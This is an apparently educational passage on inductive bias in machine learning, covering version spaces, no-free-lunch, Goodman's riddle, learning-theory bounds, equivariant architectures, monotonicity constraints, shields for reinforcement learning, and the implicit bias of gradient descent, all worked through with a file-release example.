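# Inductive bias and what learned systems generalise to

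## What inductive bias is and why every learner needs one

Inductive bias is anything, other than fit to the training data, that makes a learning system favour one generalisation over another. A spam filter trained on ten thousand emails has to classify the next one, which differs from all of them. Many rules sort the old emails correctly but classify the new one differently, and the filter's inductive bias is whatever in its design or training determines which of those rules it ends up with. The term comes from machine learning, in which programs derive rules from examples, but the underlying problem is older. Since David Hume in the eighteenth century, philosophers have asked what justifies inferring the unobserved from the observed. Developers of AI systems now face this problem in practice, because they can check a system on only so many cases and want it to act on their values in all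 the others.

The standard definition of bias comes from Tom Mitchell's 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, which used the word for "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training cases. Waters and Honenberger retrace his argument in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025). The version space is Mitchell's term for the set of all generalisations that fit the data. Because they all fit, a learner needs some other basis for choosing among them. Without one, it can only store the cases it has seen and can predict nothing about new ones. Mitchell's examples of useful biases include factual knowledge of the domain, knowledge of where the data came from, and a preference for simple and general rules. For neural networks, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) lists more technical sources of bias, namely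 the architecture, the optimiser, the loss function and the regulariser (a penalty that steers training away from certain solutions).

The word "bias" is a little unfortunate because it has two other meanings that Mitchell did not intend. Statisticians use it for a systematic gap between predictions and true values, as with a scale that reads two kilos heavy. In debates about fairness it usually means unequal treatment of social groups, as when a hiring program marks down women. Inductive bias can lead to both. A learner that favours smooth curves may take on some statistical bias and still make fewer errors overall, because its predictions scatter less. A learner that favours a pattern involving race or sex may produce a socially biased rule. Waters and Honenberger hold that some inductive bias is necessary for any induction and that particular ones can be quite bad. The need for some bias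 therefore doesn't justify any particular one.

### Releasing a file

Suppose a system learns when to release a requested file. Its input is four yes/no features of each request: whether the file's owner is asking (O), whether the file is private (P), whether the matter is urgent (U), and whether the request is in writing (W). Its designers have the rule "release if the owner asks" in mind, but they give the system five past decisions instead of stating the rule.

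| O | P | U | W | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

Four yes/no features allow 2⁴ = 16 different requests. A rule, or *hypothesis*, assigns a yes or a no to each of them, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. The five decisions fix five answers and leave eleven open, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 rules fit the data perfectly. For any request the system has not seen, such as an owner asking orally for a private file with no urgency, 1,024 of these rules release the file and 1,024 refuse.

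Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general version by the same counting argument. With *n* possible inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* observed cases, exactly *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit, and at any unobserved input *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible output. They also state the result in terms of a *prior*, the weight a learner gives each rule before it sees the data. A learner that starts with equal weight on all 65,536 rules ends with equal weight on the 2,048 that fit the data, and it still gives each of the two possible outputs a probability of one half for any unseen request.

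### Restriction bias and preference bias

In *Machine Learning*, an early review of the field, Dietterich distinguished two general forms of bias. A *restriction bias* leaves some rules out of the *hypothesis class*, the set of all rules the learner can represent. A *preference bias* favours some rules in the class over others that fit the data equally well.

The usual textbook illustration of restriction is candidate elimination, an algorithm that tracks every rule in its class still consistent with the data by storing only the most specific and most general of them. Suppose the class consists of conjunctions, which are rules that list conditions that must all hold. A conjunction can require each of the four features to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. That gives 3⁴ = 81 rules, and adding "never release" makes 82.

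The procedure takes the five decisions in order. After the first approval, the most specific rule that fits requires a request exactly like that one: from the owner, for a private file, not urgent, and in writing. The second approved request is urgent and for a public file, so the conditions on privacy and urgency drop out, leaving "O and W". The most general rule that fits is "always release" until the third decision, which refuses a non-owner's oral request. After that, the most general rules that fit are "O" alone and "W" alone. The last two refusals change nothing, so three conjunctions fit all five decisions: O, W, and O-and-W.

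| Unseen requests | How many | Rule O | Rule W | Rule O-and-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, in writing | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Not the owner, oral | 1 | no | no | no |
| Owner, oral | 4 | yes | no | no |
| Not the owner, in writing | 4 | no | yes | no |

The restriction lets the system answer three of the eleven unseen requests, because the surviving rules agree on them. On the other eight, the rules disagree. A majority vote among the rules would not help the designers, since it would turn away every owner who asks orally.

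A restriction also helps only if the class contains the intended rule. If the designers had wanted "release if the owner asks or the file is public", no conjunction could have expressed it. *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, adds that a single mislabelled case can make the whole procedure fail.

Decision trees are the standard contrast. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and branches on the result. Every one of the 65,536 rules can be computed by some tree, so the hypothesis class excludes none of them. The learner generalises because it chooses small trees over large ones. This is a *simplicity bias*, a preference for rules that are simple by some stated measure. ID3, the classic algorithm of this type, builds its tree from the top and picks at each step the feature that best separates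 the yeses from the noes. Riddle (1999) points out that ID3 searches only part of a complete space, while candidate elimination searches all of an incomplete one. Many learners have both kinds of bias.

In the file data, O and W each separate the yeses from the noes perfectly. Either gives a tree with a single question, and no other feature does, so preferring the smallest tree cuts 2,048 rules to two. Combining this preference with the restriction to conjunctions leaves the same tie, because it discards O-and-W for being longer. A real program would still return one tree, perhaps the one whose feature came earlier in the spreadsheet. The order of the columns could then determine whether the system releases files to their owners or to anybody who writes a letter. The textbook calls this kind of dependence on the search procedure a search bias.

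Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, divide bias slightly differently, into representational and procedural. *Representational* bias defines the space of rules by setting the language for writing them and the features they may mention. *Procedural* bias determines the order in which the learner searches that space. It includes a preference for simple rules, as well as a purely practical limit on how many candidate rules the program keeps at once. A representational bias is strong if it leaves a small class of rules and correct if that class contains the target rule. Restricting rules to conjunctions of the four features is a strong and correct bias for the file problem. If the office had never recorded who owned each file, the bias would be incorrect, but nobody could tell from the training results, because W alone would still fit all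 five decisions.

One more decision, granting an owner's oral request, breaks the tie. W and O-and-W both refuse that request, so O is now the only conjunction and the only one-question tree that fits. Without a bias, the same decision helps very little, because 1,024 rules still fit, and for each of the ten remaining requests, half of those rules grant it and half refuse it. The designers would have known to supply this case only if they had noticed that the owner's requests in their five examples were exactly the written ones.

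### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996) proved the no-free-lunch theorem in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. It is the best-known result showing that a learner with no preference among rules cannot do well on every problem. The theorem concerns off-training-set error, the rate of mistakes on inputs absent from the training data. When this error is averaged over all possible target rules with equal weight, it is the same for every learning algorithm, and it is one half if there are two possible answers. The result holds when every mistake counts equally, but it can fail for some other ways of counting error.

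The file problem shows why. However a learner uses the five decisions, it produces a list of eleven answers for the eleven unseen requests. Of the 2,048 rules that might be the true one, one agrees with the whole list, 11 differ from it in one place, 55 in two, 462 in five, and one in all eleven. Averaged over all 2,048 rules, any list has 5.5 mistakes out of eleven. A learner that settled on O would therefore have the same average as one that gave the opposite of O on every unseen request.

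Wolpert illustrates this by comparing cross-validation, the routine practice of holding back some data and choosing whichever algorithm does best on it, with anti-cross-validation, which chooses whichever does worst. Averaged over all targets, the two perform equally well.

Wolpert's result depends on the equal weights, so it does not show that all learners are equally good in practice, and Wolpert did not say it does. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, discuss the main objection, which Rao and colleagues raised in 1995, that equal weights describe "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Equal weights amount to assuming that each unseen answer is a coin toss, unrelated to earlier answers, which is not how real offices decide file requests. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov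 Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, make the point about data in general. Virtually all data sets drawn uniformly at random are highly complex, while real problems disproportionately produce data of low complexity. They argue that neural networks are also biased towards low complexity.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world. He adds that merely pointing out that the world is not uniform doesn't help anyone choose an algorithm. An algorithm performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is used on, and someone has to argue for that alignment. He seems to be right, and the file problem supports him. Even if the world favours simple rules, O and W are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them.

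Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert needs to justify the equal weights and has not done so. They keep a weaker claim that needs no averaging. For any algorithm whose only input is data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. That is enough to make the choice of bias unavoidable. They also observe that many standard methods take the hypothesis class as a second input. The user then chooses the bias openly, and one can justify the method relative to that choice.

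In practice, learners often pick up bias from experience, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that they cannot get all of it that way. If we treat each complete problem a learner has solved as a single data point, the counting argument applies again, and the solved problems leave every possible next problem equally open. They imagine evolution as the learner. Each creature in a vast population computes one fixed function, and each day the creatures that give a wrong answer die. If the population began with all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth, so evolution can learn only if some functions are more common than others at the start.

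### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s without any counting. Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to support "all emeralds are green". Now call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and that hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after *t* will be blue. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but Goodman replied that a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green". The rule "expect the future to resemble the past" therefore gives no guidance until someone specifies in which respects.

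Ebtekar and colleagues give a similar riddle in arithmetic. A learner works with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, wrapping round at 19, and sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. It must then predict where 0 goes. The rule *f*(*x*) = *x* gives 0. The rule *f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) fits the same three observations and gives 9. Almost everyone prefers the first, simpler rule, but the size of the class it comes from does not explain the preference. There are 361 straight-line rules, and there are also exactly 361 cubics that share the second rule's two leading terms.

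### When the wrong rule fits

The *intended generalisation* is the behaviour that the designers want on unseen cases. For the file system, this is releasing files only to their owners. *Underspecification* means that several rules fit the training data equally well but differ on other cases, as O and W do after five decisions. In an example from Gordon and desJardins, a learner sees that a small blue toy block shaped like a cube is stable on a table and a small red sphere is not. If it prefers to build rules from size and colour, it will wrongly predict that a small blue sphere is stable.

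An input is *out of distribution* if it is of a kind that training did not contain. A new input can still be in distribution. For example, an owner's non-urgent written request for a public file is not among the five decisions, but it resembles the requests that were granted. An owner's oral request is out of distribution because it breaks a pattern that held throughout training. Underspecification can go unnoticed until such inputs arrive, because the candidate rules agree on familiar ones. In a common version of this problem, called shortcut learning, the system relies on an easy feature that happened to accompany the right answer. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* cites shortcut learning as a case where a preference for simple functions is already known to do harm.

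*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that fitted the training data but was not the intended one. A more capable version of the file system might also find documents, check formats and chase up incomplete requests. If it has learned W, it will efficiently help a stranger complete a written application and then send him somebody else's medical records, which is correct by its own rule. A system that crashed on the stranger's letter would also have failed, but that would be a failure of ability, and a much safer one.

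The obvious remedy is *explicit value specification*, which means stating the wanted values in a form that people can read, such as a rule, a reward function (a formula that scores outcomes) or a written document. This is easy for the file office, where five words would have replaced the missing sixth example. It is harder for honesty or fairness, because nobody has a short rule that covers every case. A system that learns from a written statement also still has to generalise from its wording to cases the writers never discussed.

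## Restriction bias: limiting which rules can be learned

A restriction bias helps a learner generalise because a small hypothesis class contains few wrong rules that could fit the training data by chance. This is why limiting the file-release system to conjunctions let it answer some requests it had never seen. Learning theory shows how many fewer training examples a learner needs under such a restriction, provided that it can represent the intended rule.

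### How many examples a class needs

Suppose a learner receives *m* random training cases and returns some rule from its class *H* that fits all of them. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on at least a fraction ε of new cases. A bad rule gets any single random case right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits all *m* cases with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is never more than exp(−ε*m*). With |*H*| rules in the class, the probability that at least one bad rule fits all the data is at most |*H*| × exp(−ε*m*). The lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory* credit this theorem to Haussler (1988) and derive from it how many cases keep that probability below a chosen level δ:

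*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

In a problem with ten yes/no features, the designers might want to be 95% sure that the learned rule is wrong on fewer than one new case in ten, which corresponds to ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Hypothesis class | Number of rules | Natural logarithm | Cases that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 3¹⁰ + 1 = 59,050 | 11.0 | 140 |
| All yes/no rules | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 709.8 | 7,128 |

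Ten features allow only 1,024 different inputs, so the second figure is about seven times the number of possible inputs. The formula overestimates how many examples are needed. If all inputs are equally likely, about 2,500 random draws would be enough for the unrestricted class. But that is only because the draws would cover more than nine tenths of the inputs, so the learner would have memorised most of the answers without generalising.

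The number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, so each halving of the class lowers that number by about seven at this level of ε. Going from all rules to conjunctions halves the class about 1,008 times, which lowers the number by nearly 7,000. A modest restriction on a very large class therefore makes very little difference to the number of cases needed.

The guarantee assumes that the class contains the target rule, so at least one rule will fit the training cases, however many there are. It also assumes that the training cases and the new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. The lecture slides *PFL054 PAC learning* add that this distribution must not change over time, and define a rule's true error as the probability that it misclassifies a case drawn from the distribution. A rule can therefore meet the 10% target and still misclassify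 every case of some rare type. If training contained no cases of that type, the theorem doesn't limit the rule's error on them.

### Symmetries built into a network

Engineers usually restrict a neural network through its architecture, the fixed pattern in which its units connect and share weights. The best-known example is convolution, which image networks use. A convolutional layer applies one small filter, with the same weights, at every position in the picture. A three-by-three filter has nine weights, while a layer that connected every pixel of a 32-by-32 picture to every cell of an equally large output would have 1,048,576. Except near the borders, the convolutional layer cannot detect an edge in one place and miss the same edge in another, so it does not need separate examples of cats on the left and cats on the right.

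Convolution is a case of *equivariance*. A network *f* is equivariant if *f*(*gx*) = *g* *f*(*x*) for every input *x* and every transformation *g* in some chosen group, such as all shifts or all rotations. Transforming the network's input has the same effect as transforming its output. For example, if *f* is equivariant to rotations and predicts where a thrown block will land, rotating the scene by 90 degrees rotates the prediction by 90 degrees.

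Many researchers doubt that such restrictions matter once data and computing power are plentiful. The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave this view its usual name, the "bitter lesson", arguing that building human knowledge into a system brings short-term gains but holds back progress in the long run. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested this view in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), using simulated collisions in scenes of three to ten rigid objects. A network received their positions at two moments and had to predict their positions at a third. The correct rule is equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections, as long as the direction of gravity turns with the scene. They compared a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, which they write starts from "virtually all functions", with a transformer that can represent only rules with these symmetries.

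Extra data did replace the restriction. The equivariant network needed far fewer training scenes, but the standard one caught up after thousands of passes over randomly rotated, shifted and reflected copies of the same scenes. The designers must already know that orientation is irrelevant to make those copies, so they still supply the symmetry, but through the data rather than the architecture.

Brehmer and colleagues found that extra computing power did not replace equivariance within the range they tested. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network had about half the error of the standard one at every amount of computation tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The curves fitted to the two networks' errors fall at similar rates. Extrapolated, they would cross at around 10²⁷ operations, but the rates are too uncertain for that estimate to be meaningful. Brehmer and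 colleagues caution that they studied only one benchmark and counted theoretical operations instead of running time, which may favour the equivariant network because its code is harder to run efficiently.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of equivariant networks grows with scale. Their networks predicted the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. By their fitted curves, ten times more computing power reduces the error of an unrestricted network by about 28% and that of the most strongly equivariant one by about 60%. The architectures differ in more than their symmetry, so symmetry may not explain the whole gap. But within the most strongly equivariant design, richer symmetry features also made the error fall faster as computing power increased. Penalising the unrestricted network for breaking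 the symmetry did not change how fast its error fell.

However, some researchers who model molecules are again relaxing or dropping built-in symmetries, partly because equivariant networks can be hard to train, according to the tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026). *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) also found that networks designed to be equivariant often break the symmetry in practice, because their layers handle fine detail imperfectly. Still, the two scaling studies give decent evidence that an exactly known symmetry is worth building in, even at fairly large scale.

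### A score that can never fall

The restrictions above make a learner more accurate because the physical world obeys them. Designers who want to build in a value may need it to hold even where the data disagree. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) tried to build such values into models that score people. Deontological ethics judges conduct by rules and duties instead of outcomes, and they chose the rules "do not penalize good attributes" and "favor the less fortunate".

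One study trained a small neural network on 19,064 law students' records to predict, from undergraduate grades and an admission test, whether a student would pass the bar exam. Among students with a test score of 15, the network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 as more likely to pass than those with 3.5. A method based on decision trees made similar mistakes. Few students in the data had such combinations of grades and test scores, so noise could affect the model's predictions there. A school that used these predictions to award scholarships would have put some applicants at a disadvantage for having better grades.

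The remedy is a *monotonicity constraint*. If the model is *f*(*x*, *z*), where *z* is the chosen input and *x* stands for all the others, the constraint requires *f*(*x*, *z* + *d*) ≥ *f*(*x*, *z*) for every *x*, every *z* and every positive *d*. Wang and Gupta used models that compute one curve for each input and add the results. Each curve consists of straight segments joining 20 points at fixed input values, and training adjusts the heights of those points. For a constrained input, the heights may never fall from one point to the next. If a training step breaks this order, the program moves the heights to the nearest permitted values, so 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 would become 0.2, 0.45 and 0.45. Only one curve depends on grades, and it never falls, so better grades can never lower the total.

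The monotonicity guarantee holds for every possible input, including applicants unlike anybody in the training data, whereas the finite-class bound is only probabilistic and covers only the training distribution. But the monotonicity guarantee is also much narrower. It applies only when comparing two applicants who differ in just the constrained input, and it does not ensure that either score is accurate.

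Wang and Gupta then measured how the constraints affected performance. The last two rows of the table show a ranking measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the other rows show accuracy.

| Data set | Inputs | Constrained inputs | Test result without constraints | Test result with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 2 | 2 | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit default | 2 | 1 | 81.55% | 81.60% |
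| Credit default | 24 | 6 | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| School funding requests | 2 | 2 | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| School funding requests | 28 | 2 | 0.746 | 0.746 |

In the credit data, which cover 30,000 card users in Taiwan, the unconstrained model with two inputs rated people five or six months behind on their bills as safer than people two or three months behind. Only 122 training examples were three or more months overdue. The constraint removed this error with almost no loss of accuracy. With all 24 inputs, the constrained model was 1.16 points less accurate, which Wang and Gupta attribute to the randomness of the sample. They may be right, but the difference amounts to about 70 people in a test set of 6,000, and repeated splits of the data would be needed to find out.

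The funding model had to favour poorer schools and projects that reach more students. With all 28 inputs, the largest advantage of a richer group of schools over a poorer one fell from 0.0075 to 0.0026. The constraint does not guarantee such a result. Suppose a college never scores a poorer applicant below a richer one with the same hours of extracurricular activity. Richer applicants can still score higher on average if they have more hours. Wang and Gupta prove a limit on this gap that depends on how differently the other inputs are distributed in the two groups.

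They also note that a constraint may reduce measured accuracy when the data are biased. In their toy example, past raters of CVs marked down candidates with long careers. A model that cannot penalise long careers will match those ratings less closely, and its designers should welcome the lower accuracy.

Later work has applied the method to larger networks. A network is monotone if all its weights are positive and each unit's output rises with its input. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) makes the weights positive by squaring them, and cites proofs that such networks can approximate any monotone function. In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) applied a similar constraint to networks that learn a curve on every connection. When they fitted artificial monotone functions of six inputs, the constrained network had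 a median squared error of 0.05 and the unconstrained one had an error of 16,063. The gap is probably so large partly because the unconstrained network was unstable on this task. But they also prove that a monotone network may need up to twice as many output features to keep the same grouping of the data.

The alternative is to train an ordinary network and check afterwards that it is monotone. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) classifies this check as co-NP-complete for standard networks, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. That is a good reason to build monotonicity in. Industry is also interested in monotone networks. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) mentions a credit bureau's patent on them for credit-risk indicators.

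### Shields for systems that act

An agent that takes a series of actions needs a different kind of restriction. *Bounded Morality* (2026) models rule-based ethics as a filter that removes forbidden actions and leaves the agent to pick the best of the rest. Shielding applies this to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a shield as a program, computed before learning starts, that keeps the agent within a stated safety rule during and after training.

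Engineers supply the safety rule as a logical formula, together with a coarse model of how the environment can respond. An algorithm treats the two as a game between the agent and the environment, and finds every state from which the agent can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does within the model. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake early enough to stop before the edge.

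Their simplest example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow is at most two litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening the valve could therefore add six litres before it can close again, so the shield prevents the agent from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The agent isn't given this calculation and is free to learn the cheapest way to heat the water.

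A shield can be placed before or after the agent. Before the agent, it provides a list of safe actions to choose from. After the agent, it replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses with a safe one. In the second arrangement, the learned policy may keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, so the shield has to stay in place after training. It restricts what the whole system does but may not make the policy itself any safer.

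Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, on robots in small grid worlds, on a simulated car and on the Atari game *Seaquest*. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation and left the agent's performance unchanged. They also proved that a shield enforces its rule and blocks no more actions than the environment model requires. The proof assumes that the model is correct, so the guarantee no longer holds if the tank can fill at three litres a second.

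More recent work tries to make the model easier to obtain. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates it automatically from the code of a simulated grid world, and can compute a shield against a worst-case adversary. Automatic generation is convenient, but it requires a simulator whose code already contains the rules of the world, which nobody has for a hospital. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) belongs to a line of work that limits the probability of harm, which suits settings where no action is perfectly safe.

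### Where restriction fails

No amount of data helps if the hypothesis class lacks the intended rule. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a system that learns a conjunction to predict which articles a user reads. If the user opens one about music that does not involve crime, no conjunction fits the data any longer, and the system is left with no rules. That failure is visible, but most modern learners return the closest available rule without warning. Suppose a drug helps up to a certain dose and does harm beyond it. A model that must never rate a higher dose below a lower one cannot represent this. Its best fit will level off, rating a dangerous dose as highly as a good one.

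Moral rules are especially prone to this problem. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) notes that they often conflict and have exceptions, and that safety constraints in engineering can also be impossible to satisfy together. For example, a car that must never leave its lane and never hit an obstacle cannot obey both rules if a tree falls just in front of it. If engineers include falling trees in the environment model, no shield exists, and if they leave them out, the proof does not cover the accident.

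A restriction also depends on someone measuring the right features and labelling them correctly. Wang and Gupta say that their method is fully effective only if designers identify and constrain all the relevant inputs. A funding model barred from penalising a school's recorded poverty can still penalise its address, which may reveal much the same thing. The constraint does not apply directly to addresses, photographs or voices, because they have no natural order. In *Seaquest*, Alshiekh and colleagues gave their shield the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers straight from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. A shield for a real submarine would depend on its gauges. No instrument measures a language model's honesty, and a second network trained to detect lies would itself have to generalise correctly.

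For large networks, the class often excludes too few rules to matter. An image classifier with 25 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2⁸⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With ε = 0.1, the finite-class bound would require about 5.5 billion labelled pictures. Networks of this size have learned well from roughly a million pictures, so the size of the class cannot explain their success.

Restriction is still the strongest tool for a value that somebody can already write down. Wang and Gupta could state their rule about good attributes in a sentence, and the tank's engineers had a formula for its water level. In both cases the restriction extends the stated rule to inputs or situations that training never covered, but it cannot supply anything the rule leaves out. A designer who cannot say what fairness requires in a new kind of case cannot write a constraint for it, and the system's behaviour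 there will depend on which of the remaining rules its training favours.

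## Preference bias: which of the fitting rules a learner picks

Engineers can specify a preference bias by penalising complicated rules. But much of a learner's preference usually comes from things nobody chose for that purpose, such as the training algorithm and a network's random starting weights.

### Penalties and priors

To state a preference openly, engineers have the program minimise a sum:

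loss + λ × complexity

The loss measures how badly a rule fits the training data. The engineers choose a measure of complexity, and λ determines how much fit the program gives up for a simpler rule. Statisticians call this *regularisation*. Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) illustrates it with a polynomial, a curve of the form *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*² and so on, with a heavier penalty on each higher power. The program leaves the coefficients of the higher powers near zero when the data lie on a straight line and uses them when the data bend. Wilson fitted three problems of different complexity with a second-degree polynomial, an ordinary 15th-degree one and a penalised 15th-degree one. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two at every training set size.

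The same sum has a reading in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rule after the data arrive (its posterior) is proportional to the probability it gave the data (its likelihood) times its prior:

P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) × P(rule)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the most probable rule minimises −log P(data | rule) − log P(rule). The first term is a loss and the second is a penalty. A popular prior is 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is the rule's description length (the number of bits in its shortest description), so each extra bit halves the prior.

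Suppose one rule for releasing files takes ten more bits to describe than another, so its prior probability is 1,024 times smaller. Suppose also that clerks depart from the true rule in one decision out of ten. Each past decision that only the longer rule gets right then multiplies the odds in its favour by nine. Three such decisions give a factor of 729, which is too small to overcome the prior, but four give 6,561, which is enough. If both rules fit every decision, the shorter rule stays 1,024 times more probable however many decisions arrive.

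A prior also removes the difficulty with large hypothesis classes. The finite-class bound depends on how many rules the class contains, and for a network with 25 million weights it asked for billions of pictures. Wilson gives a version that depends on the prior of the learned rule *h* instead. With probability at least 1 − δ over *n* random training cases,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

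With the prior 2⁻ᴸ, ln(1/P(*h*)) is about 0.69 × *L*, and the size of the class no longer appears in the bound. With a million pictures and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to about 17 if describing the network takes all 800 million bits of its weights. That is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the trained network compresses to 100,000 bits, the square root comes to 0.19. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that Lotfi and colleagues calculated for a network with millions of weights. With 95% confidence, the network misclassifies at most 16.6% of new pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

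These bounds still assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. "Release if the owner asks" (O) and "release if the request is in writing" (W) are both short and both fit the five decisions, so the bounds give them the same guarantee.

### Simple in which language?

A rule's description length depends on the language it is written in. If an office's software has a field for "in writing" but has to work out ownership from account histories, W takes a few characters and O takes a page of code. Goodman's imaginary speakers, who grew up with the word "grue", would find "all emeralds are grue" the shorter hypothesis.

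The standard way to limit this dependence starts from *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that produces a given output. By the invariance theorem, an object's complexities in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that is the same for every object. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as its example. One can write a Python interpreter in LISP. Putting it in front of any Python program gives a LISP program with the same output, so an object's LISP complexity exceeds its Python complexity by at most about the interpreter's length. The same argument works with the languages swapped.

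In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor that gives more weight to shorter programs, roughly in proportion to 2⁻ᴸ for a program of length L. It makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that, by the invariance theorem, changing the programming language changes that number only by a constant. The choice of language therefore matters less when data are plentiful.

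The constant can be large, though. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Andrey Kolmogorov, after whom the measure is named, supposed that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of 300 bits changes the ratio of two priors by a factor of 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. *LT²C²* (2013), which proposes a complexity measure for short sequences, calls the choice of language a fundamental problem for such sequences, because any given sequence is minimally complex on some machine. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) likewise warns that invariance is far from guaranteeing that two such predictors make the same predictions.

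*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that picking out a natural language by requiring a short interpreter in some reference language only moves the choice to the reference language. Another defence of Solomonoff's predictor is that its different versions converge as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) accepts this but objects that the predictor is uncomputable and that its computable approximations lose the universal convergence.

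The theorem gives even less assurance about a system that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes choices of language that make AIXI, an idealised agent built on Solomonoff's prior, misbehave drastically. A predictor sees the right answer after every mistake, whereas an agent that never tries an action may never learn that its prior was wrong about that action. Even for a predictor, a limited number of mistakes can still do serious harm if one of them releases somebody's medical records.

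### What gradient descent prefers

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The program computes how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Even when the loss has no penalty term, this procedure favours some fitting rules over others.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains why gradient descent picks a particular perfect fit for linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the input features. If there are more weights than training cases, infinitely many settings usually fit perfectly. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero are always a sum of such multiples. Only one perfect fit, *w*\*, has that form. Any other equals *w*\* plus some vector *v* at right angles to every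 training input, because both fits give the same outputs on those inputs. Then *v* is also at right angles to *w*\*, so by Pythagoras the other fit's squared length is |*w*\*|² + |*v*|², which is larger than |*w*\*|². Gradient descent from zero therefore finds the fitting weights with the smallest *norm*, or length. From any other starting point, it finds the fitting weights nearest to that point.

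Suppose a system has one training case with two features. The intended feature has size 1, a coincidental cue has size 3, and the target output is 1. The weights fit if *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 1, and the designers want (1, 0), which ignores the cue. Gradient descent starts from (0, 0), with a step size of 0.05 and half the squared error as the loss. The first step reaches (0.05, 0.15), with an output of 0.5, and the second reaches (0.075, 0.225), with an output of 0.75. Every step halves the error and moves the second weight three times as far as the first, so the weights approach (0.1, 0.3). The general formula in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the same weights.

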